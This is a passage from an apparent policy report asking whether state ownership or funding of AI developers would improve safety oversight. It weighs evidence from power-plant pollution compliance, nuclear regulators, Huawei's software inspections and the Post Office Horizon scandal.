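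The gigafactories could give Europe more leverage than a small equity fund would. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has few places to get them, so a threat to withdraw access would be serious. A gigafactory's operator could require any customer training a model above the AI Act's threshold to show its test results before receiving the last of its compute. This would add a quick sanction to duties the developer already has, without creating a second set of rules.

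France has taken equity in Mistral, its leading AI developer, through Bpifrance, which has invested since the company's first large round in 2023. Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral's announcement named the investors and stressed the company's independence, but it gave no safety terms. Bpifrance may have negotiated some privately, since investors in private French companies normally keep their shareholder agreements confidential. If it did, outsiders can't check whether Mistral keeps to them, and a threat to stop funding Mistral would be less effective because it has many other investors.

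India's government helps approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies pay for AI chips that private companies supply. It bans resale to stop recipients from selling the subsidised compute at the market price. Davies and Vipra warn that such voucher schemes give the state less control over the infrastructure and how people use it. The data centre's private operator, rather than the ministry, can see what a customer is running.

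South Korea has shown that a government can enforce a demanding technical condition against a major national company. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build sovereign models with public compute and data, and planned to assess them about every six months and drop the weakest. The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained themselves. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, for using an image-processing component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also dropped NC AI for its lower scores.

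This is some of the best evidence for conditional finance in AI. The ministry staged its support, set a requirement that outside experts could check, and carried out its threat even though Naver was an obvious national champion. The threat was easier to carry out than it would be for a government with a single favoured developer, because the ministry had other teams to fund and could eliminate one without ending the programme.

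The condition protected national independence, though, and did not require caution. Engineers could compare the weights of Naver's component with Alibaba's and see that they matched. A test for dangerous abilities would give a less certain answer, and a team might argue that it had failed for a harmless reason. The condition also served the ministry's main goal of buying a more independent model, whereas a safety condition could require the ministry to delay the model it was paying for.

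## Power plants: does a state police what it owns?

Public and private owners in the United States run similar power plants under the same pollution laws, so researchers can compare how often each kind of owner breaks the rules and how regulators respond. Nobody can yet do this for AI developers. In the history of nuclear power, several governments have also had the same body promote and inspect reactors, an arrangement the pollution records don't cover.

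### Public and private plants under the same laws

Wilson and Rachal doubted in 1977 that a government could regulate itself, but for decades researchers tested the idea almost entirely through case studies. Konisky and Teodoro tested it on two national datasets. From 2000 to 2011, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act. Public bodies owned about 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. From 2010 to 2013, they followed 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act, each serving at least 10,000 people. Public bodies owned 89% of the utilities.

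The study's two hypotheses were that public agencies would break the rules more often than companies, because compliance takes more political effort for them and violations have milder consequences, and that regulators would punish them less severely. A regulator that penalises a city may lose on appeal, since public bodies tend to do better than companies in court and in the legislature. Its staff may also see the city's managers as fellow public servants.

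Konisky and Teodoro controlled for differences between states and between years, and for each facility's size, recent penalties and past violations. They also controlled for local poverty, income, unemployment and racial makeup. For water utilities, they controlled for where the water came from and whether the utility bought it from a wholesaler.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Absolute difference | Statistically significant? |
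|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals: any violation in a year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals: high-priority violator | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | Under half a point | No |
| Plants and hospitals: fine after a violation | 20% less likely | About 5 points | Yes |
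| Water: health violations | 14% more | 0.02 per utility a year | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 per utility a year | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | Less likely | About 3 points | No |

The gap in compliance is small in absolute terms. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some rule, and about 5% were high-priority violators, which usually means they were exceeding pollution limits. Public ownership raised each figure by roughly one percentage point compared with similar private facilities.

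The gap in fines is larger and is the study's best evidence of leniency. Less serious offences probably don't explain it, since public owners were more often high-priority violators. But regulators were almost as likely to impose some sanction on a public plant as on a private one, such as a formal warning or an order to fix the problem. They may have decided that a fine would only take money from local taxpayers and that an order would do more good. The lower rate of fines is therefore weaker evidence of poor policing than it first appears.

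Some of the compliance gap may also have causes other than ownership. The air-pollution analysis didn't adjust for a plant's fuel or age, which could explain part of the gap if cities owned more old coal plants than private companies did. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the federal records, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the wide variety of facilities in the larger sample.

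Most of the public power plants in the study also did not belong to the governments that policed them. Local governments owned 302 of the 346, while the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforced the law. Fining a city's power plant costs the federal government nothing. The leniency therefore can't come mainly from an owner protecting its profits, which is what critics fear when a government buys shares in an AI developer. Sympathy between public servants, or the political influence of cities, is a likelier explanation.

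The state-owned facilities come closer to a true owner-regulator conflict, since state agencies do most of the day-to-day enforcement. The higher rate of general violations disappeared among these facilities, but the sample included only 107 state-owned plants and hospitals, so this result is weak evidence either way.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against using the findings as a simple argument for privatisation, which he said could reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015), a policy brief on the same research, lists privatisation as one possible remedy, alongside subsidies to help public agencies comply and changes to regulators' incentives.

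### The disagreement over drinking water

Earlier research on water had found little effect of ownership. *Public or Private Drinking Water* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005) used records from every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003. Public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed limits on contaminants, and private ones were somewhat more likely to break the rules on monitoring and reporting. The pattern reversed among systems serving more than 100,000 people. The published version, *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008), concluded that ownership did not generally affect compliance, but that systems did better where customers and regulators could compare them with others nearby.

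Konisky and Teodoro dispute that reading. They point out that Wallsten and Kosec's results contain several differences between public and private systems, and they consider the two studies broadly consistent given their different methods. Part of the disagreement is about how large a difference has to be to matter. The samples also differ, because Konisky and Teodoro left out the small systems that make up most of the industry.

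A later study with far more data matches Konisky and Teodoro's findings on contamination but not on monitoring. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) covered 317,587 water systems from 1988 to 2017. Public systems had more violations of contaminant and water treatment rules, while private systems had more monitoring violations. These results held when the analysis excluded places such as petrol stations and restaurants that have their own water supply.

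Monitoring violations make the contamination figures hard to interpret, because a utility that skips a water test can't fail it. The 2020 study found that many private systems missed a required sample and never submitted it. Some private owners may have skipped tests on purpose, since a missed sample usually costs less to fix than contaminated water. The study therefore does not conclude that public water is less safe. AI developers could create the same problem, since a company that never tests a model for dangerous abilities will have no worrying results to report.

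The ownership records are unreliable too. The US government's auditor, the GAO, found that the EPA gives states no definitions of the ownership types they report and doesn't correct their mistakes. If the errors are random, they make public and private systems look more alike than they are.

Sorensen Montoya avoided much of this problem by collecting data by hand on municipal systems that private companies had bought. After a sale, a system had 1.4 fewer violations, and an index of regulated contaminants in its water fell by 20%. Following the same system from one owner to the next gives stronger evidence than comparing different systems at one time. The drop in contaminants also suggests that the water really improved. But towns choose which systems to sell, and a buyer may bring money for repairs that the town couldn't raise. The improvement could then come from new investment, which a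 grant to the town might also have paid for.

Supporters of public ownership expect voters to make a public owner careful. Bodere, Brancaccio and Kang tested part of that idea in California and found that about 39% of local governments spent too little on water quality. Further investment there would have produced benefits worth about 4.5 times its cost. Underinvestment was more common where elections were less competitive, and a shortage of skilled staff also held governments back. Politicians did respond to what residents wanted, but how well a public owner looks after its citizens seems to depend on whether its leaders can lose an election and whether it employs people who can do the work.

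### The Tennessee Valley Authority

A federal agency regulating a federally owned company is a closer test of whether a state polices what it owns. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, generates electricity for much of the American south-east. Konisky and Teodoro note that the TVA has been the most studied example of a government regulating itself.

The TVA's best-known conflict was over the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The TVA resisted the law that requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects and the Endangered Species Act, which protected a small fish in the river. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the almost finished dam. A committee of senior officials then refused to exempt it from the Act, but Congress exempted it in 1979 with a clause in a spending bill, and the TVA completed it. Private companies also lobby for exemptions, but the TVA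 could present its dam to Congress as a federal project on which taxpayers' money had already been spent.

The TVA resisted the Clean Air Act as well. It preferred to disperse sulphur dioxide from its coal plants through tall chimneys rather than remove it from the smoke. In 1978 it agreed to a settlement that required much larger cuts in emissions. By then, citizen groups and two states had sued, and President Carter had begun to appoint new directors. Public ownership had helped the TVA resist, but it also let the president change its leadership without waiting for a court.

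The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal regulator, had a more immediate power over the federally owned TVA because it could keep reactors idle. In 1985 the TVA shut all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems and needed the NRC's approval to restart them. The first did not return to service until 1988, and one at Browns Ferry in Alabama stayed closed until 2007.

Both disputes involved the same owner, but the regulators had different powers. A coal plant can usually keep running while its owner argues about pollution, so delay favours the owner, whereas the owner of a closed reactor loses money until it satisfies the regulator. A government that both owned and regulated an AI developer might have a similar choice between penalising a release afterwards and requiring approval beforehand. Stalling would help the developer less if it needed approval, provided that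 ministers couldn't overrule the body that grants it.

### When utilities sold their reactors

Other studies examine whether nuclear plants became more dangerous when their owners had more reason to seek profit. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety to increase profits.

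*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold with how it changed at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends. Hausman also adjusted for the reactors' technology and size.

No American reactor had a catastrophic accident in the period, so Hausman used more frequent warning signs. Blandford and May argue that minor incidents deserve study because they can foreshadow larger accidents. Hausman's main measure was initiating events, which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes that indicate a malfunction. She also counted fires and serious enforcement actions, and measured the radiation that workers received. All four measures improved at the reactors that changed hands, though the estimates were imprecise because the events were rare.

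Safety does not seem to have declined at the sold plants, even though their reactors ran more. In a summary of her research, Hausman noted that the plants' electricity generation rose by about 10 percentage points, which could have exposed them to more accidents.

Her explanation is that an outage costs an independent producer more than it costs a price-regulated utility. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour. A month's closure would cost its owner about $29 million in sales and save little, because nuclear fuel is cheap. A regulated utility can often recover its costs through the prices regulators let it charge, so it has less reason to prevent faults that cause closures.

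Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods of this research. The effect of a sale on initiating events became much smaller and less significant. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised.

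The claim that the sales improved safety now looks fragile because it depends heavily on two years. But nothing in Lei and Tsai's results suggests that safety got worse, as critics of the sales had predicted it would. These events are so rare that a modest change in either direction would be hard to detect.

Most of the reactors in Hausman's study went from one private owner to another, so it is not a study of privatisation. The sales changed how much the owner could gain or lose in the market. Hausman calls the sellers "public utilities", meaning that they served the public, not that the public owned them. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), a related study, defines the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. The exceptions include two reactors that the state-owned New York Power Authority sold in 2000.

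The studies therefore test the effect of profit pressure, not state ownership. They are still relevant to the argument about rescue, because a utility that can pass its costs to customers resembles a state-owned firm that can pass its losses to the treasury. If Hausman is right, operators take more care when a fault costs them money. That would support critics of soft budgets such as Kornai, but it would not show that a public owner is worse than a private one equally protected from losses.

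Hausman also stresses that the incentive relies on a strong regulator. The owner of an unsafe reactor loses revenue only if somebody can shut it down, and she warns that her result might not hold under less strict rules. It might also fail at a plant that was about to close, because the owner would have few future profits to protect. Fear of lost sales also could not make an owner careful enough about a catastrophe, because the law limits how much the owner would have to pay.

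Results from other countries are another reason not to generalise. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors in 38 countries and recorded public or private ownership separately from whether the plant sold into a competitive market. Electricity industry reforms were followed by large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but by modest gains or none elsewhere. Benson measured how much of the time reactors were available, which is different from safety because stopping a reactor for a precautionary inspection makes it less available and possibly safer.

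### Regulators that promoted nuclear power

A regulator can favour an industry without owning any of it. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The AEC owned laboratories and weapons factories, but private utilities owned most of the commercial reactors it licensed.

The two duties came into conflict in public hearings, which began in 1972, on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core after a pipe breaks. Some of the AEC's own experts doubted that the systems would work as well as its rules assumed, and critics accused the agency of playing down those doubts to avoid slowing the industry. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave reactor licensing and inspection to the new NRC, and research and development to a separate agency.

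Separating promotion from regulation by law didn't immediately produce a tougher regulator. Many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and kept working under similar rules. In 1979, a reactor at the privately owned Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

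#### Chernobyl

The Soviet state both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It also owned the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, which a ministry ran, and state institutes had designed the reactor. A 1983 test on the same type of reactor in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should reduce power, could briefly increase it. The designers knew of this flaw but did not correct it before it contributed to the explosion in April 1986. The operators were running a test at the time with important safety systems switched off.

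The Soviet Union created a separate committee for nuclear safety in 1983, but it had little power over the ministries. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that Soviet regulation had been ineffective and that the country's nuclear industry had lacked a proper safety culture.

Chernobyl is a fair example of a disaster under state ownership, but it is poor evidence about ownership alone, because the Soviet Union also had no free press to report the flaw, no independent courts where residents could sue and no elections the government could lose. Supporters of public ownership rely on those pressures to make a state careful.

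#### Fukushima

A private company, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, where the reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for further study and did not build a higher sea wall. It gave the regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that height cut off the power and caused three reactors to melt down.

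An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between TEPCO, its regulators and the government. It found that the regulator had known for years that a tsunami could cut off the plant's power, but had not made TEPCO act. TEPCO was privately owned, and the regulator was lenient towards it despite holding no shares in the company. But the regulator's position can't fully explain the outcome, because the Onagawa plant, further north, also had a private owner and the same regulator. It survived a tsunami of similar height because its owner had built it on higher ground.

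TEPCO's later history makes it unusually easy to distinguish the effects of ownership from those of regulation. In 2012 the Japanese government acquired a majority of the company's voting rights in a ¥1 trillion rescue. That year it also replaced the old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the economy ministry. In 2021 the Authority found security failures at TEPCO's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and barred the company from loading fuel there. The ban lasted until the end of 2023, even though restarting the plant would have earned money for a company the state controlled.

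The same company thus faced a stricter regulator after the state took control of it. The disaster may explain much of the change, since no Japanese regulator could risk looking lenient after 2011. Even so, a large public stake did not stop an independent commission from imposing a costly ban.

France is a similar example without a recent disaster. In 2017, when the government owned more than four-fifths of the nuclear operator EDF, the independent safety authority ordered EDF to temporarily shut down all four reactors at Tricastin because it feared that an earthquake could breach a canal embankment and flood the site.

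| Case | Main owner of the reactors | Regulator's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States before 1975 | Mostly private | The AEC also promoted nuclear power | Accusations that it played down safety doubts |
| Soviet Union, 1986 | State | Weak committee in a state that promoted the industry | Chernobyl |
| Japan, 2011 | Private | Part of the ministry that promoted the industry | Fukushima |
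| TVA reactors from 1985 | Federal government | Separate commission | Closures of up to 22 years |
| France, 2017 | Mostly the state | Independent authority | Ordered four reactors to shut |
| TEPCO, 2021 | Mostly the state | Independent commission | Barred it from loading fuel |

These cases are a selection of well-known events, so they can't show how often each arrangement fails. They do show that a state can police a nuclear company it owns, and that private ownership doesn't guarantee the state will police a company.

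#### Does closer scrutiny make reactors safer?

An independent regulator improves safety only if its scrutiny changes what operators do. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides some evidence that it does. American reactors that had longer operating-licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after the study adjusted for many other differences. Reviews also tended to take longer when state governments took part. The longer reviews may have uncovered faults, or companies that were already more willing to make changes may have had longer reviews.

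Inspection quality can vary even under one independent regulator. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC disproportionately sends less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by only 0.3 percentage points, but that improvement would save the industry an estimated $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

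Outside scrutiny may also affect operators' reporting more than their safety. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, studied incidents at French nuclear plants since 1978. Monitoring by local groups led operators to report incidents more faithfully but had little or no direct effect on safety. A closely monitored plant can therefore have a worse official record than an equally safe plant whose operator reports fewer incidents.

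### How much of the gap comes from ownership?

The environmental data give a rough idea of what public ownership does when the regulator, in this case the EPA, has no duty to promote the industry. On the available figures, public plants still had about one more violator per hundred plants than private plants did, and about five fewer fines per hundred violations. Some leniency therefore seems to come from public ownership itself, or from something that usually accompanies it, such as a tight local budget.

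No comparable figure exists for a regulator that also promotes the industry. The AEC and Fukushima suggest that this conflict can do serious damage even without public ownership, and the US and Japanese governments both responded by separating the two jobs. Neither case shows how many violations a more independent regulator would have caught. Promotion could have a far larger effect than ownership, especially for rare disasters, but that is a judgement from a few cases.

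The two kinds of evidence also concern different harms. Konisky and Teodoro counted routine violations, where the earlier model of safety spending predicts state ownership will look worst. The pollution records can't show whether state ownership looks better for rare disasters, and Chernobyl is a single case in a country whose government had little reason to fear its citizens.

Researchers could use existing records to better separate the effect of ownership from the effect of the regulator. The NRC inspects both the TVA's reactors and private ones, so comparing its penalties for equally serious violations would hold the regulator constant while ownership varied. In Japan, most nuclear utilities other than TEPCO remained private when the new regulator took over in 2012, so a change of owner couldn't explain any change in how strictly they were regulated. Researchers could then compare TEPCO's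 treatment with theirs to see whether the state's majority stake made the regulator more lenient.

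## Telecoms and postal networks: state backing and engineering faults

Faults in telecoms or accounting software can stay hidden for years, unlike smoke from a power plant, which an inspector can measure. Critics of state backing suspect that it helps companies grow faster than they improve their engineering. Hidden faults are also a problem for supporters of public ownership, because a state shareholder can insist on repairs only if it notices the fault.

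### Chinese state credit and Huawei's growth

Huawei makes equipment for phone and internet networks. In February 2004 the Export-Import Bank of China agreed to provide $600 million in export credit to support Huawei's sales abroad, according to Light Reading's *Export Credit Boosts Huawei* (2004). That December the state-owned China Development Bank (CDB) added a $10 billion line of credit over five years. Huawei said this money was solely for "international expansion", Light Reading's *Give Them Credit* reported. In March 2009 ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, announced a $15 billion line of its own (ZTE, 2009). Six months later CDB increased Huawei's line to $30 billion (Light Reading, 2009).

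These sums were ceilings, and CDB lent much less. A Huawei spokesman told the Taipei Times (2011) that the credit was for Huawei's customers, who had received $2.99 billion since 2005. That was under 3% of the company's sales over the period. But in a letter cited by China Daily (2011), Huawei put CDB's lending to its customers at $10 billion, or about 9% of sales. The reason for the difference is unclear.

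According to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese state lending, the China Development Bank (CDB) lent $400 million to Axis, an Indonesian phone company, in 2011. The loan was part of a $1.2 billion package from several banks for Huawei equipment, and Axis had seven and a half years to repay it. AidData also reports that a 2009 CDB loan of $60 million to Vietnam's state-owned EVNTelecom required no repayment until 2014. Terms like these could win customers with little cash, so the loans may have mattered more to Huawei's growth than their share of its sales suggests.

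By 2010 Huawei had 15.7% of the world market for network equipment, compared with 19.6% for the Swedish company Ericsson. Nobody has established how much of Huawei's growth came from state credit, since it also charged low prices and spent heavily on research.

Huawei says its employees own it and the government holds no shares, though some scholars doubt that the employees have much control. If Huawei's account is right, the company is an example of state credit rather than state ownership. A bank lending to an Indonesian phone company mainly needs to know whether the borrower can repay, and has little reason to inspect the software in the equipment.

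### What British inspectors found

The best evidence on Huawei's engineering comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Oxfordshire that Huawei owned. It opened in 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about Huawei's role in the country's networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products the laboratory would examine. The laboratory's staff had high-level security clearance and could read Huawei's source code. An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC published the results each year.

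In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that one version of the software in a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts data, and 304 partial copies. Engineers have to update every copy when somebody discovers a flaw. A later version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

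Huawei's programmers had also broken the company's own rules. In a part of the base station's software that handled outside traffic, 22% of the text-copying commands of one type were unsafe versions that could let an attacker corrupt the machine's memory. Some code gave an unsafe command the name of a safe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

British officials first demanded better control of Huawei's development process in 2010. HCSEC described many of the remaining problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings. After the NCSC pressed again in 2018, the company accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. The board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

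The next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), described critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault in the process, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. Huawei had also taken 18 months to start replacing an outdated operating system.

Huawei did better in 2020: it repaired every vulnerability that HCSEC reported, and only a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed a new operating system or replacement. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. Inspection had led Huawei to fix particular faults without changing how it wrote software.

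### Did the credit cause the faults?

No public evidence shows that state credit caused Huawei's faults. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had interfered. It did not examine how Huawei financed its growth.

State credit may still have contributed to Huawei's engineering faults. If it helped Huawei win customers quickly, engineers may have had to adapt products for too many of them at once. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base-station software, which multiplied the work of checking it. But rapid growth could have the same effect on a company with no state support, and Huawei chose how many versions to maintain. To isolate the effect of credit, researchers would have to compare Huawei's code with that of a company that had grown as fast on private money.

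No laboratory has published similar reports on Ericsson or Nokia, so even a simple comparison with Huawei is impossible. Total Telecom's *GCHQ reports serious and systematic defects in Huawei software and security* noted that vulnerabilities are fairly common in the industry. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2. The failure was serious, but one outage is weak evidence of the overall quality of Ericsson's code. Ericsson and Nokia also benefit from Swedish and Finnish export credit, so neither is a clear example of a company without state backing.

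Huawei's record shows that a company can receive generous state credit and become a world leader while its software remains poor. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its components, and the National Cyber Security Centre feared this would make some products too hard to assess.

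### American subsidies and the removal of Chinese equipment

The United States used a condition on public money to keep Huawei out of its networks. Telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service in rural and poor areas. In 2019 the telecoms regulator, the FCC, banned recipients from spending the fund's money on equipment or services from any company that posed a national security threat. It applied the ban to Huawei and ZTE in 2020.

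The ban left carriers' existing equipment in place. In 2020 Congress told the FCC to reimburse small carriers for replacing it, and provided $1.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) put the approved costs at $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided. The FCC at first offered carriers about 39.5% of their approved costs, Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* reported. Viaero, a rural carrier, told the FCC that it could not finish the work with so little, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*.

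In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing money. The smaller carriers then received their full allocation, with a deadline of 8 May 2026. The FCC repaid the loan that September, after an auction of radio frequencies (FCC, 2026).

By 15 June 2026 carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects in the main group, or 42%. Only 13 were complete in the December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding probably helped, but the new deadline came at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

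Nearly complete projects also count as unfinished. Country Wireless, in Wisconsin, had five towers left when it asked for more time, according to a later FCC order. It was short of qualified crews. Most of the other carriers that missed the May deadline also received extensions. Level 3, a larger company outside the main group, has until May 2027 and was allocated less than 30% of its approved costs.

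Under the programme's rules, a carrier that doesn't correct a breach must repay everything it received, and the FCC can bar it from other subsidies. The penalties in two recent cases were much smaller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused to let inspectors into two sites. A Utah provider that couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Full repayment is hard to demand from a small rural carrier because it might leave the carrier's customers without service.

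*House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that a congressional investigation had found weaknesses in the wider effort to remove Chinese companies from American networks.

The American condition is easy to check because it names suppliers, but it doesn't require the replacement equipment to have better software. A government could similarly deny public money to a particular AI developer without learning whether the developers it does fund are careful.

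### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office is a wholly government-owned company. Self-employed operators, known as subpostmasters, run most of its branches. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the private technology company Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually made the operator repay it. It also prosecuted operators for theft and false accounting, using Horizon's records as evidence.

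*Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, in The Independent, reports that around 1,000 operators were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of these cases. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's welfare department prosecuted about 100 operators with the Post Office's support. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. Compensation had passed £1.2 billion for 9,100 people when the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*. Taxpayers are covering most of the cost.

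#### What the shareholder's representatives knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the first volume covers human harm and compensation, and that government oversight is a separate topic. Volume 1 was still the only volume on the inquiry's website in July 2026, so the inquiry had not yet published its conclusions about the government as shareholder, though it had heard extensive evidence.

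After trials in 300 branches in 1999, the Post Office learned that its Horizon software was causing "difficulties and trauma" for operators, Computer Weekly reported. The Shareholder Executive, a group of officials that later became part of UK Government Investments (UKGI), represented the government as owner but had no seat on the Post Office's board until 2012. When Alan Bates, a former operator and campaigner, wrote to the responsible minister in 2010, the reply described Horizon as a matter for the company. Officials had relied on the Post Office's assurances that the system worked.

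The government's representatives learned more after one of them joined the board. In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, reported that the Post Office knew of software defects that had affected 76 branches. The firm had not yet found evidence of system-wide problems, and ministers repeated that reassurance to Parliament. The same month, a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Board members told the inquiry that they had not seen this advice at the time.

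In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte told the board that Fujitsu could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the operator's approval. This mattered because prosecutors had argued that only someone in the branch could have caused a shortfall. Deloitte had reviewed documents but not tested the system. The government had a director on the board, but the warning led to neither an independent test nor an immediate review of past convictions.

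In 2015 a minister asked the Post Office's new chairman to take a fresh look at the complaints, and he commissioned a barrister, Jonathan Swift, to do so. Swift recommended further investigation in early 2016. On legal advice, the chairman did not give the full report to the board, which included the government's director. The minister received only a summary. The Post Office later stopped some of the follow-up work because operators were suing it.

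The shareholder's representatives asked questions, but they mostly asked the company's managers and accepted their answers. They didn't obtain the full Swift report at the time or commission their own engineers to examine Horizon. In its closing submissions to the inquiry, UK Government Investments (2024) set out separate roles for the company's executives, its board and its shareholder. Such a division is normal, but it meant the shareholder depended on managers to report their own mistakes.

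A lawsuit funded by private investors finally exposed the faults. More than 550 operators sued, and their lawyers and technical expert obtained Fujitsu's internal records. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so.

#### How much was due to state ownership?

The Post Office case is strong evidence that a public owner will not automatically protect citizens. The government had full control, and the victims could vote and complain to their members of Parliament. Political pressure helped bring in Second Sight, but the Post Office still defended its old convictions for years afterwards.

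The Horizon scandal is weaker evidence that a private owner would have done better. Fujitsu was private, and some of its staff knew about the bugs. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and such evidence was difficult for an operator to find without access to Fujitsu's records. The Post Office's power to investigate and prosecute people who owed it money would have been dangerous under any owner.

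### Deutsche Telekom and slow broadband

R Street uses the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom as a warning against state shares in AI developers. Germany began selling the company in 1996 but kept a large stake. R Street argues that state backing gave Deutsche Telekom less reason to take risks and more reason to lobby for rules that protected its old copper network. Germany then fell behind Scandinavia in broadband.

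The comparison with Scandinavia undermines the argument. The Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, the country's main telephone company, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia. Britain's former monopoly, BT, has been fully private since 1993, yet Britain was also slow to replace copper with fibre. Competition and regulation may explain these differences better than ownership does.

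The evidence for R Street's concern about lobbying is better. In 2007, when the government and its development bank held about a third of Deutsche Telekom, Germany passed a law that largely exempted the company's new high-speed network from having to share access with competitors. The European Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2009. Germany also wanted the company to invest, so its shareholding may not have been the main motive, but critics expect this kind of favour from a government that regulates a company it partly owns.

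R Street describes the cost as lost economic efficiency, and none of this shows that Deutsche Telekom was less safe. A closer test of safety came in late 2016, when malware disrupted the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Within days, a similar attack hit customers of TalkTalk, a private British company, and of the Post Office's broadband service. Both state-backed and private companies had sold vulnerable equipment.

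### Can an owner judge technical risk?

In the 2010s the British government knew far more about the software of Huawei, a foreign company, than about Horizon, the accounting system that the state-owned Post Office used to prosecute people. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had only 39 staff at the end of 2019, but they were specialists who could read the code and report problems directly to the National Cyber Security Centre and the network operators. The government's director on the Post Office board could vote but depended largely on papers from the company's managers.

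The government also had different reasons to look for software faults in the two cases. It saw Huawei as a possible security threat, while it wanted the Post Office to depend less on subsidies. Officials who distrust a supplier may examine its software more closely than officials who are responsible for a company's success.

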